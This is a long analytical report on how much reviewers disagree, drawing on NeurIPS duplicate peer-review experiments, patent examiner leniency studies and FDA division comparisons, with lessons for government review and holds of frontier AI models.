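Many studies get around this by assuming that examiners rank cases in the same order and differ only in where they draw the line. In the terms above, they assume there is no pattern noise. That assumption is doubtful wherever anyone can test it. *Judicial Errors*, a working paper on Canadian refugee appeals, used the several stages that cases pass through to calculate a higher minimum for disagreement. Judges disagreed on at least 17 percent of appeals, two and a half times the estimate from existing methods, and the data contradicted the usual assumption. Patent studies can't test it as directly, because two examiners never judge the same application.

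### Judging the same case twice

In a noise audit, several reviewers independently judge the same cases. The audit measures how much their judgments differ, so it can be done without knowing the right answers. At an insurance company that Kahneman studied, underwriters' quotes for the same customer differed by about 55 percent, while executives had expected a difference of about 10 percent.

Experts on rare risks can differ even more. *Improving the use of expert opinion in disease risk analysis* audited seven experts who estimated disease risks to the sihek, a bird that conservationists planned to release. Their best guesses differed by 94 to 151 percent on average, depending on the disease. In a second round of estimates, noise fell for only seven of the 20 quantities, rose for nine and stayed the same for four. Estimating what criminals might do with a new AI model seems at least as hard,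 so officials shouldn't assume that a round of discussion will bring two teams' estimates closer together.

The best-known duplicate reviews of real cases come from NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. In 2014 the two program chairs had separate committees review the same submissions, about a tenth of the total, and they revisit the experiment in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021). *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes how their successors repeated it on a larger scale in 2021. The 2021 committees didn't know that anyone else was reviewing the same papers.

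| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in the comparison | 166 | 882 |
| Papers accepted by each committee | 43 and 44 | 206 and 195 |
| Papers on which the committees split | 43 (25.9%) | 203 (23.0%) |
| Splits expected if both accepted papers at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Share of acceptances that the other committee rejected | 49.4% | 50.6% |

The committees did better than chance, but about half of the accepted papers would have been different with different reviewers. This inconsistency can't be seen in the acceptance rates, which were nearly the same for the two sets of committees in 2021 (23.4 and 22.1 percent).

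Many of the splits were close calls. When Beygelzimer and colleagues counted certain borderline decisions as agreements, based on notes from the people in charge of each paper, the share of splits fell to 16 percent. They also showed some of these people the other committee's reviews. In 48 percent of the replies, respondents said the paper could have gone either way. In 45 percent, they stood by their own committee's decision, and in 7 percent they thought the other committee had been right. Some splits were more worrying because one committee had found an incorrect proof or a flawed method that the other had missed. A frontier model reviewer could miss a dangerous ability in the same way.

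The committees also had to flag papers that raised ethical concerns, which more closely resembles deciding whether to hold a model because few papers qualify. One set of committees flagged 23 papers and the other 22, but only three papers were flagged by both. The two sets still agreed on more than 95 percent of papers, since both left nearly all of them unflagged. When holds are rare, an agency can report high overall agreement even if its reviewers choose almost entirely different models to hold. It should also publish how much their holds overlap.

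One problem with the 2021 experiment is that the researchers who submitted papers knew about it. For 50 papers, they replied only to the reviewers who had given the higher scores. An AI developer that knew two teams were testing its model might likewise give more help to the friendlier one, so an agency running a duplicate review should make sure both teams get the same material from the company.

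The 2014 data can also be used to separate level noise from pattern noise. Cortes and Lawrence divided the variance of reviewers' scores, on a 10-point scale, into 1.28 for quality that reviewers agreed on, 0.24 for some reviewers scoring higher overall, and 1.27 for opinions particular to one reviewer. The second figure is level noise squared and the third is roughly pattern noise squared, so system noise was about 1.2 points. Adjusting for strict and lenient reviewers would have removed only about a sixth of the noise variance.

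Ward, Jones and Bornmann (2026), in *Judges matter more than papers in post-publication research assessment*, found a similar pattern in 239,521 ratings of published biomedical papers by 12,649 experts. Differences in overall severity explained 11.5 percent of the variance, and differences in which qualities the experts rewarded explained 49.5 percent. The papers and their journals explained only 7 percent, and the measured biases, involving gender and where people worked, explained less than 1 percent. The 49.5 percent may be too high, since the experts chose which papers to rate and also supplied the tags that described each paper's qualities. At least three-quarters of the papers had only one rating, but excluding those papers hardly changed the estimate. If capability reviewers resemble these experts, most of their disagreement will come from rewarding different qualities, which hold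 rates can't reveal.

### Why frontier review has too few cases

Suppose a regime has reviewed eight models from each of two developers, and has held four from one and two from the other. The hold rates are 50 and 25 percent, which looks like clear favoritism. The standard error of the difference, meaning roughly how far it would typically stray from the true difference by luck, is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 8 + 0.25 × 0.75 / 8) = 0.23

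The observed difference is 0.25, or about one standard error, and researchers usually want about two before they rule out luck. If every model had the same three-in-eight chance of a hold regardless of developer, the two developers would still differ by two or more holds 44 percent of the time.

How many reviews would be enough? The usual standard is 80 percent power, which means an 80 percent chance of detecting a real gap of this size, with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm when there is no gap. The number needed for each developer is

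(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.75) / 0.25² ≈ 55

where 1.96 comes from the false-alarm rate and 0.84 from the power. A developer that releases five covered models a year would need eleven years to reach 55. By then, the models, the tests and most of the staff would have changed, so the early reviews would reveal little about the current regime. The same arithmetic applies to two reviewers with hold rates of 50 and 25 percent, who would need about 55 cases each, assigned at random.

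Duplicate review requires fewer cases. If the same two reviewers judge the same models, and the stricter one holds every model the other holds and some others, about 30 shared models are enough, compared with 110 separate ones. The reviewers don't have to wait for 30 new releases, because they can score old models again or score written files of test results with the verdicts removed. Using files costs less but misses any disagreement that arises during elicitation, so an agency should have two teams test at least some models from the start.

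Eight duplicate reviews still won't give a precise disagreement rate. If two teams split on two models of eight, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 65 percent. But the agency will know which two models they split on and can ask both teams why, which is impossible with a pair of hold rates. For a regime that reviews a few dozen models a year at most, duplicate review is the only practical way to find out how consistent its reviewers are. It takes considerable extra work, though. The 2021 NeurIPS experiment raised the reviewers' workload by about 10 percent to duplicate a tenth of the papers, and skilled testers of frontier models are scarcer than conference reviewers.

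### Mistakes in reading the results

Differences in case mix can look like differences in leniency. A team that specializes in models with strong hacking abilities will probably hold more models than other teams, even if all of them apply the same threshold. The dispute over why some of the FDA's drug divisions approve faster than others is partly about case mix. Statistical adjustment corrects only for recorded differences between cases. Random assignment also balances unrecorded ones, and duplicate review avoids the problem because both teams judge the same case. Even with identical cases, a high approval rate can come from poor skill rather than a high threshold for a hold. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cite a study of radiologists in which differences in skill accounted for about 40 percent of the variation in leniency. A team that is bad at elicitation will find fewer dangerous abilities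 and pass more models, and lowering its threshold would not fix that.

Reviewers can also agree and be wrong. Cortes and Lawrence point out that if both NeurIPS committees had picked papers by counting references, they would have agreed perfectly on a bad selection. Fischman imagines a court with two judges who decide every case wrongly in the same way. Adding a third judge who is always right would make the court more accurate but less consistent. Two teams that use the same weak tests can agree that a dangerous model is safe. If every reviewer distrusts the same company, a noise audit won't detect that bias, but an agency could check for it by giving some reviewers the file with the developer's name changed.

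Finally, errors in opposite directions don't cancel when each does its own harm. In Hidden Brain's *Our Noisy Minds*, Kahneman notes that an insurer whose quote is too high will probably lose the customer to a competitor. Another quote that is too low doesn't bring that customer back and may also lose money. A regime that wrongly holds one company's safe model and wrongly clears another's dangerous one does harm both times, even if its average strictness is right. Schuster (2023) argues in *The Patent Examiner Sweepstakes* that noise in patent decisions may average out in the long run but still gives value to undeserving firms and undermines faith in the system.

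Some procedures also favor errors in one direction. *Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026) models this with the winner's curse, in which the highest of several uncertain bids tends to be an overestimate. The same thing happens if any one reviewer can impose a hold, because the most alarmed reviewer then decides. With reviewers A, B and C, that rule would hold all four models, because B would hold all four. If all three reviewers had to agree, only Model 4 would be held.

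## How much patent examiners differ

Patent examiners are probably the best-studied example of reviewers who apply the same legal standard and reach different results. The US Patent and Trademark Office has about 8,000 examiners, according to a figure Schuster quotes, and they handle several hundred thousand applications a year. With that many cases, researchers can detect differences that would not show up in a few dozen model reviews. They have found that whether an applicant gets a patent depends partly on who examines the application, and they have traced a good part of the difference to how the office manages its examiners.

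### How examination works

A patent application describes an invention and lists claims, which define what the owner could stop others from doing. The office sends each application to an art unit, a team of about eight to fifteen examiners who cover the same technology, and the unit's supervisor assigns it to one of them. The examiner searches the "prior art", meaning earlier patents and publications, and applies two main tests. The invention must be novel, meaning that no single earlier document already covers it. It must also not be obvious, and to judge this the examiner may combine several documents and ask whether a skilled person would have thought to put them together. Examiners reject most applications at first. The applicant then narrows the claims or argues back, and the examiner either allows the patent or issues a final rejection. According to Lemley and Sampat's *Examiner Characteristics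 and Patent Office Outcomes*, this takes three to four years on average, but the examiner spends only about 18 hours on the application.

Lemley and Sampat also asked about two dozen current and former examiners and supervisors how applications reach a particular examiner. Most supervisors assigned applications by the last digit of the serial number. A minority gave the oldest waiting application to whoever had just finished one. Neither method depends on whether an application deserves a patent, so many researchers treat assignment within a unit as close to random.

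Righi and Simcoe (2018), in *Patent Examiner Specialization*, tested the assumption that supervisors assign applications at random, using data on 2.7 million applications, 12,338 examiners and 590 art units. If assignment were random, about 1 percent of the tests should have rejected randomness at the 1 percent level, but about 25 percent did. Examiners tend to get applications in technologies they know, even within very narrow categories. The pattern is strong in chemistry, biotechnology, semiconductors and mechanical engineering, and weaker in computing.

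Some of the apparent differences in leniency may therefore reflect differences in the applications examiners receive. However, Righi and Simcoe found little evidence that supervisors send the broadest or most valuable applications to particular examiners, and differences in technology explained much of the unevenness they did find. Lemley and Sampat also found no systematic difference between the applications given to experienced and new examiners, for example in length. So comparisons within a unit are still informative, especially in computing, but less reliable than if applications were assigned at random. The most convincing evidence comes from studies that avoid comparing examiners with each other, either by following the same examiner over time or by checking a second office's decision on the same invention.

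### The gap between lenient and strict examiners

For *Are All Patent Examiners Equal?*, Cockburn, Kortum and Stern (2003) first interviewed about 20 current or former examiners and as many patent attorneys. One remarked that "there may be as many patent offices as there are patent examiners". To test this, the researchers took 182 patents whose validity a federal appeals court had ruled on between 1997 and 2000. They also collected 298,441 patents that the same examiners had handled over their careers.

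The examiner's identity explained about 12 percent of the variation in how often later patents cited a patent, and about 8 percent of the variation in how long approval took. The differences between examiners remained after the researchers controlled for technology and year. The court upheld 48 percent of the 182 patents. It was about 14 percentage points less likely to uphold a patent when the examiner's average citations were one standard deviation higher.

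There are two plausible explanations for the link between citations and overturned patents. A generous examiner may allow broad claims, which later inventors often have to cite and which are easier to overturn. Or the examiner may work in a fast-moving field where inventors cite each other heavily. Adjusting for detailed technology made the link stronger, which favors the first explanation. But the sample of 182 patents is small and unusual, since few patents ever reach that court. The study also found no sign that patents issued by experienced examiners are less likely to be overturned, though it could easily have missed a modest effect.

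Cockburn and colleagues started from granted patents, so they couldn't measure how often each examiner refused an application. Lemley and Sampat could, because they followed 9,960 applications filed in January 2001. The office had granted 72 percent of them by June 2008. Within the same art unit, examiners in their first two years granted about 66 percent of applications, while those with eight or more years granted about 78 percent. The more experienced examiners also added 1.7 fewer citations to earlier patents, from a baseline of about 6.5, which suggests that they searched less. They were 13 percentage points more likely to grant a patent without ever issuing a rejection.

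Veterans might grant more because they are better at finding the patentable part of an application. Tu (2012), in *Luck/Unluck of the Draw*, similarly suggests that examiners who handle many applications may know the field better and write good rejections faster. Lemley and Sampat's results make greater skill an unlikely explanation of the experience gap, because an examiner has to reject something before negotiating an applicant down to a narrower claim, and the veterans were rejecting less.

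The same pattern appears in the roughly 2,700 applications that also went to the European Patent Office. American examiners with at least eight years' experience were about as likely as beginners to grant a patent that the European office had granted, but 12 percentage points more likely to grant one that it had refused. Lemley and Sampat rightly do not treat the European decisions as the correct ones, since that office has its own critics. But the comparison does show that examiners mostly agree on strong applications and differ on doubtful ones.

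A gap of 12 points between the averages of two groups understates the gap between individuals. Frakes and Wasserman (2016), in *Patent Office Cohorts*, estimate that the identity of the examiner alone explains about 20 percent of the variation in grant rates. Suppose that this refers to the variation in individual yes-or-no decisions, 68 percent of which were grants in their data. The standard deviation of leniency would then be

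√(0.20 × 0.68 × 0.32) = 0.21

An examiner one standard deviation more lenient than average would grant about 89 percent of applications, and one who is one standard deviation stricter would grant about 47 percent. That 42-point gap includes differences between technologies and some luck, so the gap between a typical lenient examiner and a typical strict one in the same unit is smaller, probably between 12 and 42 points. That is still a large difference for applicants, who can't choose their examiner.

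Grant rates also miss some differences between examiners. Two examiners may both grant seven applications in ten, one after a single exchange of letters and the other after four. *Bigger and Better Patent Examiner Statistics* (Tu, 2019) therefore counts the formal letters, called office actions, that an examiner writes for each patent granted. That number may matter almost as much as the final decision to a company in a hurry.

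### Less time, more patents

Lemley and Sampat suspected that the office's quotas explain why experienced examiners are more lenient, but they couldn't separate the effect of quotas from that of experience itself. Examiners earn credits for a first decision on an application and for closing the case, but none for searching longer or demanding further amendments. Each promotion also raises the number of cases they must finish.

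Frakes and Wasserman, in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant*, separated the two by following the same examiners through their promotions. Their main analysis covers 1.16 million applications decided between 2002 and 2012 by about 9,000 examiners. It compares each examiner with their own earlier record, so someone who has always been generous doesn't distort the result. The grades in the table are steps on the federal pay scale. The hours are for applications about artificial intelligence, which get some of the longest allowances, while the grant rates cover all fields.

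| Grade | Hours allowed | Rise in grant rate since GS-7 (points) | Rise after also separating out years of experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| GS-7 | 45.1 | | |
| GS-9 | 39.5 | 3.8 | 2.6 |
| GS-11 | 35.1 | 7.7 | 3.3 |
| GS-12 | 31.6 | 11.5 | 4.9 |
| GS-13 | 27.5 | 14.8 | 6.6 |
| GS-13, may sign first decisions alone | 25.3 | 16.8 | 8.4 |
| GS-14, may sign everything alone | 23.4 | 18.6 | 10.3 |

The same examiner's grant rate rises by 10 to 19 percentage points as the time allowed falls by about half. Examiners with less time also search less and reject fewer applications as obvious, the kind of rejection that takes the most work to write.

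Time pressure pushes examiners toward granting patents, because the law treats an application as patentable until the examiner sets out a reason why it isn't. An examiner who runs out of time before finding one is supposed to grant the patent. If applicants had to prove their case instead, hurried examiners might well refuse too many applications.

Promotion changes supervision as well as time. Examiners gain the right to sign their own decisions at the last two steps in the table, but those steps account for only about a fifth of the total rise in grant rates in the first set of estimates and about a third in the second. Most of the increase came while a senior colleague still had to approve the work. Higher pay doesn't explain the increase either, because examiners also get raises within a grade, yet their grant rates eventually fall if they stay in it. After nine years at GS-14, an examiner's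 rate was more than 5 points lower than on arrival.

The office also does not seem to promote examiners for being generous. Those who rose quickly were, if anything, stricter by temperament. A remaining weakness is that the estimates for low grades depend on the minority of examiners who stayed in those grades for more than a year.

The extra patents seem to be worse. After promotions that cut examiners' time, the patents they granted were less likely to succeed in both Europe and Japan, where the standards are similar and the offices spend more on each application. In an earlier version of the paper, Frakes and Wasserman calculated that giving every examiner as many hours as a GS-7 examiner gets would lower the office's overall grant rate by about 14 percentage points, or nearly a fifth.

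Once promotions are accounted for, experience has a much smaller effect. Grant rates rise by 7 or 8 percentage points over an examiner's first few years, then fall, and by year 14 are about where they started. So experienced examiners seemed more lenient mostly because the office gave them less time and because of the year it had hired them.

### Hiring and training

Patent examiners' grant rates differ by the year they were hired, and the differences last for decades. In *Patent Office Cohorts*, Frakes and Wasserman compared examiners by hiring year, using decisions from 2002 to 2012. Over that period, examiners hired in 1993 granted 83.7 percent of their applications, while those hired in 2007 granted 48.4 percent.

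Most of that gap has other causes. The 2007 hires made all their decisions in later years, when the whole office was stricter, and they were more junior and had more time per case. Once Frakes and Wasserman adjusted for these differences and for technology, about 11 points remained, less than a third of the raw gap.

The remaining 11 points fit the office's history. In the 1990s its leaders encouraged examiners to treat applicants as customers. Around 2003 they launched a campaign for higher patent quality, and the examiners who joined then were stricter from the start. Existing examiners became stricter too, but never as strict as the new ones. When the leadership became more permissive again around 2010, new hires were more permissive too. Examiners seem to keep applying what they learned in their first year even after the policy changes.

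The office may have been hiring different kinds of people in those years, rather than shaping them differently. But in 2006 it gave some new examiners eight months of training and others the usual two weeks, depending on their technical field. After adjustment for field, the group with more training had a grant rate 2.3 percentage points lower. Both groups came from the same job market in the same year, so the difference probably comes from the training. The effect is small for seven and a half extra months, though. The training may have worked mainly by passing on the strict attitude of the time, in which case the same course in 1995 could have made examiners more lenient.

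### Differences that management may not remove

Frakes and Wasserman estimate that the year of hiring explains about 20 percent of the lasting differences between examiners. The other 80 percent includes the effects of specialty, chance and personal habits, which nobody has cleanly separated.

Cockburn and colleagues found in interviews that when the office told examiners to treat applicants as customers, some changed how they dealt with applicants' attorneys, while others maintained that it made no difference to their daily work. The same instruction can therefore increase disagreement among examiners. Some examiners also keep a personal collection of favorite documents to search first. Examiners learn the job from a small number of mentors and presumably pick up their habits.

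Specialists are also hard to supervise. In some mechanical units, one person handles nearly every application in a narrow field, and a manager would have to learn the field before checking a decision. In units where several examiners share a field, colleagues can notice when someone is unusually generous. Specialization also has benefits. Righi and Simcoe found that examiners who were one standard deviation more specialized had grant rates about 3 percentage points lower, perhaps because they know where to look for prior art. An office that broke up specialties to make its examiners more alike might make its decisions more consistent but less well informed.

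Schuster used Kahneman's approach to measure noise separately for the two main tests, novelty and obviousness, and found that examiners were about equally noisy overall in rejecting applications on either ground. There was some evidence that more experienced examiners varied less on novelty but more on obviousness. A likely reason is that novelty has something close to a checkable answer, because one earlier document either covers the invention or doesn't. Obviousness depends on what a hypothetical skilled person would have thought of, and examiners who are wrong about that rarely find out, so years of practice may just make them surer of their own version of the standard.

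Schuster also compared American decisions with European ones on the same inventions. Stricter examiners were more likely to match the European result, both when they granted and when they refused. A higher bar alone would have made their grants more accurate but their refusals less accurate. So if the European office is usually right, which Schuster assumes and Lemley and Sampat do not, strict examiners are probably also more careful or more skilled. In that case, an office that asked its strict and lenient examiners to adopt a standard between the two would lose accuracy.

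### What an examiner's leniency changes

A lenient examiner can help a young company a great deal. Joan Farre-Mensa, Deepak Hegde and Alexander Ljungqvist (2020), in *What Is a Patent Worth?*, studied start-ups applying for their first patent. Five years later, start-ups that won a patent because they drew a lenient examiner had on average 55 percent higher growth in employment and 80 percent higher growth in sales than those that drew a strict examiner and were refused. The patent helped them raise money from venture capitalists and banks. Two companies with equally good inventions can therefore grow at very different rates because their applications' serial numbers sent them to different examiners.

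Leniency also affects what a successful applicant gets. Schuster found that patents from lenient examiners tend to be broader, that their owners are more willing to pay the fees to keep them, and that the owners' share prices rise more when the office grants them. Leniency can also expose other firms to lawsuits. Feng and Jaravel (2016), in *Who Feeds the Trolls?*, found that companies which buy patents to sue over them, rather than to make products, tend to buy patents granted by examiners who allow small advances with vaguely worded claims.

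In *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?*, however, Bhaven Sampat and Heidi Williams found that granting patents on human genes had, on average, no important effect on how much scientists went on to study those genes or how many products companies developed from them. Many scientists had feared that such patents would block later work. Sampat and Williams compared genes in successful and unsuccessful applications, and also used differences in examiners' leniency to estimate the effect.

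One result is about the applicant and the other is about everyone else, so they don't conflict. Together they suggest that inconsistent review can be very unfair to companies while doing little damage to the purpose of the review, and presumably the reverse can happen too. The gene study covers only one field and one kind of harm, so it doesn't show that differences between examiners are harmless to the public in general.

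All of these estimates depend on applications being assigned to examiners almost at random, so Righi and Simcoe's objection applies to them. If an examiner's leniency partly reflects a specialty, and companies in that specialty happen to grow faster, then some of the apparent benefit of a patent comes from the field. Researchers can reduce the problem by comparing applications within narrower technical categories, but Righi and Simcoe found that examiners specialize even within those. The start-up effects are probably too large for this to explain them entirely, but the exact percentages are somewhat uncertain.

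### What carries over to model review

Capability reviewers have at least as much discretion as patent examiners. Judging whether a model completed a hacking task is rather like judging novelty, because someone can check the answer. Judging whether the model would give real attackers meaningful help is more like judging obviousness, and reviewers hardly ever learn whether they were right. If Schuster's finding holds in this setting, hiring experienced reviewers will lead to more agreement about test results and possibly less about what the results mean. An agency that wants reviewers to agree on what counts as meaningful help will have to define it better, since experience alone is unlikely to produce agreement.

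The findings about time probably apply to model testing too. Under the American framework a developer can release its model unless officials step in, so testers who run out of time will tend to let dangerous abilities through, much as rushed examiners let through weak patents. But examiners get a fixed number of hours for each kind of application, and nothing public suggests that American testers do. A team with a month for one company's model and ten days for another's could treat the two very differently while applying the same threshold. Recording how many hours of testing each model received would take little effort and would reveal such differences even with very few cases.

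Time pressure won't always favor release, however. The June hold on Fable 5 was also a hurried decision. Hurried reviewers default to whatever seems safe, which for a patent examiner is granting the patent but for a frightened official may be stopping the product.

The lasting effect of first impressions is a particular worry for an agency as unsettled as CAISI. Testers who joined when the emphasis was on helping American companies may keep a different idea of acceptable risk from those who joined after the summer's alarms. Leaders who announce a new threshold should expect it to change the judgment of new staff more than that of existing staff. They should also be wary of assuming that a short course will remove the difference, since eight months of training did little at the patent office.

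Some of the patent results don't transfer, most clearly the effect sizes. The 10-point effect of halving the time depends on the law, the quotas and the mix of applications in one office, so there is no reason to expect the same number for AI models. Patent examiners also mostly decide alone, while several testers usually work on a model together, which could average out their individual leanings. But a few senior officials then decide what to do about the results, so one person's leniency can affect every developer.

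An unlucky patent applicant also has ways to recover that an AI developer lacks. Of the applications in Lemley and Sampat's sample that became patents, 26 percent had first received a "final" rejection. Their owners amended the claims, asked for an interview or filed again, and they could also appeal. A developer can change its safeguards and resubmit, as Anthropic in effect did with its new classifier, but it can't get back the weeks it loses. Overly lenient decisions are also harder to undo for AI models. A court can cancel a bad patent years later, as happens in about half of the disputes that reach the appeals court, but nobody can recall published model weights.

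## How much drug reviewers differ

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) handles far fewer products than the patent office. It approved about 25 new drugs a year between 2005 and 2013, and it reviews them in teams and against target dates. In those respects it is closer than the patent office to frontier model review. But the small number of cases has made it harder for researchers to agree on how consistent the agency is. In particular, they disagree about whether some of its divisions are faster than others or simply get easier drugs.

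### How the FDA reviews a drug

A company that wants to sell a new drug submits an application to the FDA with the results of its animal and human trials. The application goes to a division that specializes in a group of diseases, such as cancer or neurology. A reorganization that began in 2019 raised the number of divisions from 17 to 27. Physicians, statisticians, pharmacologists, chemists and others each write an evaluation, and a division or office director then decides whether to approve the drug. The FDA sometimes asks a committee of outside experts for advice before the decision. If it doesn't approve the drug, it sends the company a list of deficiencies, which the company can fix before resubmitting for another round of review.

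Each drug application has a target date for the FDA to finish its review. *FDA Drug Approval* (2020), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, explains how the dates are set. The FDA aims to finish a standard review in ten months and a "priority" review in six. Priority status generally goes to drugs that would significantly improve the treatment of a serious condition. The FDA allows two more months if the active ingredient is new to the United States, and may add another three if the company submits major new information during the review. Under an arrangement dating from 1992, drug companies pay fees to fund reviewers, and the FDA promises to meet its targets for most reviews.

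### Whether some divisions are faster

DiMasi, Milne and Tabarrok (2014), in *An FDA Report Card*, compared how long 12 FDA divisions took to approve 184 new drugs from 2004 to 2012. On average, the cancer division took 204 days from first submission to approval, and the heart and kidney division took 769. The medians, which are less affected by a few very slow cases, were also far apart, at under 200 days for cancer and antiviral drugs and nearly 600 for neurology.

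DiMasi and colleagues concluded that the slow divisions were inefficient. The cancer division had a heavier workload per staff member than any other, and its drugs were no less likely to carry the FDA's strongest safety warning. They ranked the divisions by combining a score for workload with a score for output. The cancer and antiviral divisions ranked highest, and neurology, heart and kidney, and psychiatry ranked lowest. They calculated that companies would save $874 million a year in development costs if the other divisions closed half the gap with the cancer division.

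However, the scoring gives divisions credit for priority drugs twice, once for workload and once for speed. It counts priority status as extra work because priority drugs have tighter deadlines, but those deadlines also make the reviews shorter. About 86 percent of the cancer division's drugs had priority status, compared with a third of neurology's and none of psychiatry's.

The FDA's drugs director at the time, Janet Woodcock, replied that reviews for different diseases are hard to compare and that cancer reviewers had better drugs to review, according to the trade magazine MM+M. The next year she and three colleagues published figures to support this in *What drives differences in review times among CDER divisions?* (Schick, Miller and colleagues, 2015), which examined 250 new drugs, 117 of which had received priority reviews. Mezher's *What Causes Variations in Review at CDER?* (2015)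 reports that the larger a division's share of priority drugs, the shorter its median review time. The agency had a stake in the answer because its fee program was coming up for renewal, and Pink Sheet's *Once More, With Statistics* describes the analysis as part of the agency's effort to make its case formally.

The correlation supports Woodcock but isn't conclusive. A drug that works very well tends to get priority status and is also easy to approve, so the pattern could reflect better drugs, shorter deadlines or both. It would also appear if some divisions were more lenient and granted priority status more readily.

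GAO later analyzed 637 applications that companies submitted in fiscal years 2014 to 2018. The median first review took about two months longer in the gastroenterology division than in the anti-infective division. After GAO adjusted for each application's target date and the number of special programs for serious diseases it qualified for, all but two divisions averaged between 7 days faster and 5 days slower than the overall average. The cancer division was 22 days faster, and the blood disease division was 16 days faster.

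| | DiMasi and colleagues | Schick and colleagues | GAO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 184 approved drugs | 250 approved drugs | 637 applications, whether approved or not |
| What they compared | Time from first submission to approval, including extra rounds | Median review time and share of priority drugs | Time to the first decision |
| What they took into account | Staffing, workload, safety warnings, length of clinical trials and other signs of difficulty | Priority and other fast-track status | Target date and number of special programs |
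| Result | The slowest divisions took about three times as long as the fastest | Divisions with more priority drugs were faster | Most divisions were within two weeks of each other |

GAO's result is often a better guide to efficiency, but it doesn't refute the earlier one, because GAO measured the time to the first decision, while DiMasi and colleagues measured the time to approval, including any months the company spent preparing a new submission. The cancer division's drugs needed an average of 1.04 rounds of review, and neurology's needed 1.73.

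Priority status can't explain most of the gap that DiMasi and colleagues found. If every priority review were exactly four months shorter, the difference in priority shares would make cancer reviews faster than neurology reviews by

(0.864 − 0.333) × 4 months = 2.1 months

The actual difference in average approval times was 431 days, or about 14 months. Much of the rest probably comes from the extra rounds.

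So the important difference may be how readily divisions approve drugs. Neurology may have returned more applications because the evidence in them was weaker, which is plausible for diseases that are hard to treat, or because its reviewers demanded more. None of the three analyses compared the strength of the evidence, so they can't rule out that cancer reviewers would have approved some of the drugs that neurology sent back.

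### What review times leave out

The FDA met its target for 97 percent of the first reviews in GAO's data, and the target date alone explained 82 percent of the variation in their length. A review's length therefore mostly reflects its target date, and a strict division can take as long as a lenient one. If American model reviews come to last 30 days routinely, their length will be just as poor a measure of strictness.

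Adjusting for the target date can also hide inconsistency, because FDA staff help set that date. They decide whether a drug deserves priority status and whether new material from the company justifies a three-month extension. The gastroenterology division extended the date for 36 percent of its applications, and the division for transplant and eye drugs extended it for none. If one division grants priority status more readily than another would, its reviews will be shorter, but the adjustment will attribute the difference to the drug.

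GAO also examined the outcomes of 634 requests for "breakthrough therapy" status, which gives companies closer guidance from the FDA while they develop a promising drug. The agency granted 39 percent overall, but the neurology division granted 13 percent and denied 81 percent. The blood disease division denied only 17 percent, partly because companies withdrew nearly a third of their requests to it. Outcomes in the other divisions were about what one would expect from the overall rates. GAO couldn't determine whether neurology applied the criteria more strictly or received weaker requests. Stricter reviewers or less convincing drugs could also explain why neurology was the outlier in approval times.

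The evidence that reviewers demand is harder to count. The FDA typically wants two well-controlled trials, but it can accept less, or accept a "surrogate endpoint", such as tumor shrinkage, in place of direct proof that patients live longer or feel better. FDA officials told GAO that the cancer and blood disease divisions might weigh risks and benefits differently from the others, since patients with a fatal illness and no other treatment may reasonably accept more danger. The diseases each division handles justify that kind of difference, but they would not justify two divisions wanting different amounts of proof for equally serious diseases.

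In a 2003 survey by the health department's inspector general, which DiMasi and colleagues cite, 75 percent of responding companies considered reviews inconsistent across divisions. One said that a company might shop around for a division if more than one could review its drug. Companies have an interest in complaining about their regulator, but they also see the requests for extra data, which review times don't capture.

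### Disagreement within a review

Reviewers on the same team also disagree. *Disagreements Within the US Food and Drug Administration* (MacGregor, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) examines the files that the FDA published on all 174 new drugs it approved from 2011 to 2015. Of these files, 42 (24 percent) record at least one disagreement. In 12 files (7 percent), the reviewers or their managers disagreed about whether to approve the drug. Disputes over the conditions of approval, such as safety warnings and follow-up studies, appeared in 35 files.

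These figures don't measure system noise. Only 18 of the 155 disagreements were between reviewers in the same discipline. The others involved different disciplines or senior officials. A statistician who doubts a trial's results and a physician who worries about side effects do different jobs and aren't interchangeable. The reviewers also worked together and could resolve differences before writing anything down. The files cover only approved drugs, so any disagreement that ended in a refusal is missing.

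Specialists opposed approval more often than their managers did. Medical reviewers took a side in six disagreements over approval and opposed it in five. Division directors were involved in nine and opposed it in one. The difference is partly due to studying only approved drugs, since someone with the authority to approve each one must have been in favor.

A senior official can still make a large difference. In 2016 the director of the FDA's drug center approved eteplirsen, a treatment for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, over the objections of her scientific review team. *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence* (Forrest, Lodge and colleagues, 2026), a review of research, reports that she had expressed concern that a rejection could threaten the manufacturer's finances. A richer company with the same data could not have benefited from that concern.

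Disagreement among reviewers may improve decisions. In *US Food and Drug Administration regulatory reviewer disagreements and postmarket safety actions*, Eadie, MacGregor and colleagues (2023) followed the same 174 drugs after approval. Of the drugs that reviewers had disagreed about, 38 percent later received a new warning, were the subject of a safety alert or were withdrawn, compared with 62 percent of the others. The disputed drugs had also more often carried the FDA's strongest warning from the start (48 percent against 31 percent). Eadie and colleagues suggest that the disagreements led the agency to deal with risks earlier. That seems plausible, although the FDA has less to add later if a drug already has the strongest warning, and only 42 drugs were disputed. If they are right, pressing reviewers to agree could lead to worse decisions.

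This research may become harder to repeat. MacGregor and colleagues point out that the FDA has moved toward publishing one integrated review instead of a separate one from each discipline, so the published record could leave out who disagreed. Outside advice has also become rarer. The FDA usually follows the votes of its advisory committees, but Forrest and colleagues cite a study in which the share of newly approved drugs that went to a committee fell from 59 percent in 2011 to 6 percent in 2021.

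### Reviewers who later join drug companies

A reviewer who hopes to work for a drug company might review its applications less strictly. Yang (2023) tested this in a doctoral thesis, *The FDA Revolving Door*, by linking 724 reviewers to 1,121 applications from 2009 to 2019. About 20 percent of the reviewers later joined drug companies that had submitted applications in that period.

Those reviewers were no more likely than others to approve a drug in the first round. But the approved drugs they had reviewed later drew more reports of harmful effects from patients and doctors. Yang found this pattern among senior reviewers and interprets it as leniency. Junior reviewers who later left for industry instead spent longer on their reviews. Yang suggests they were trying to impress future employers with their thoroughness, since they had less power to do a company favors.

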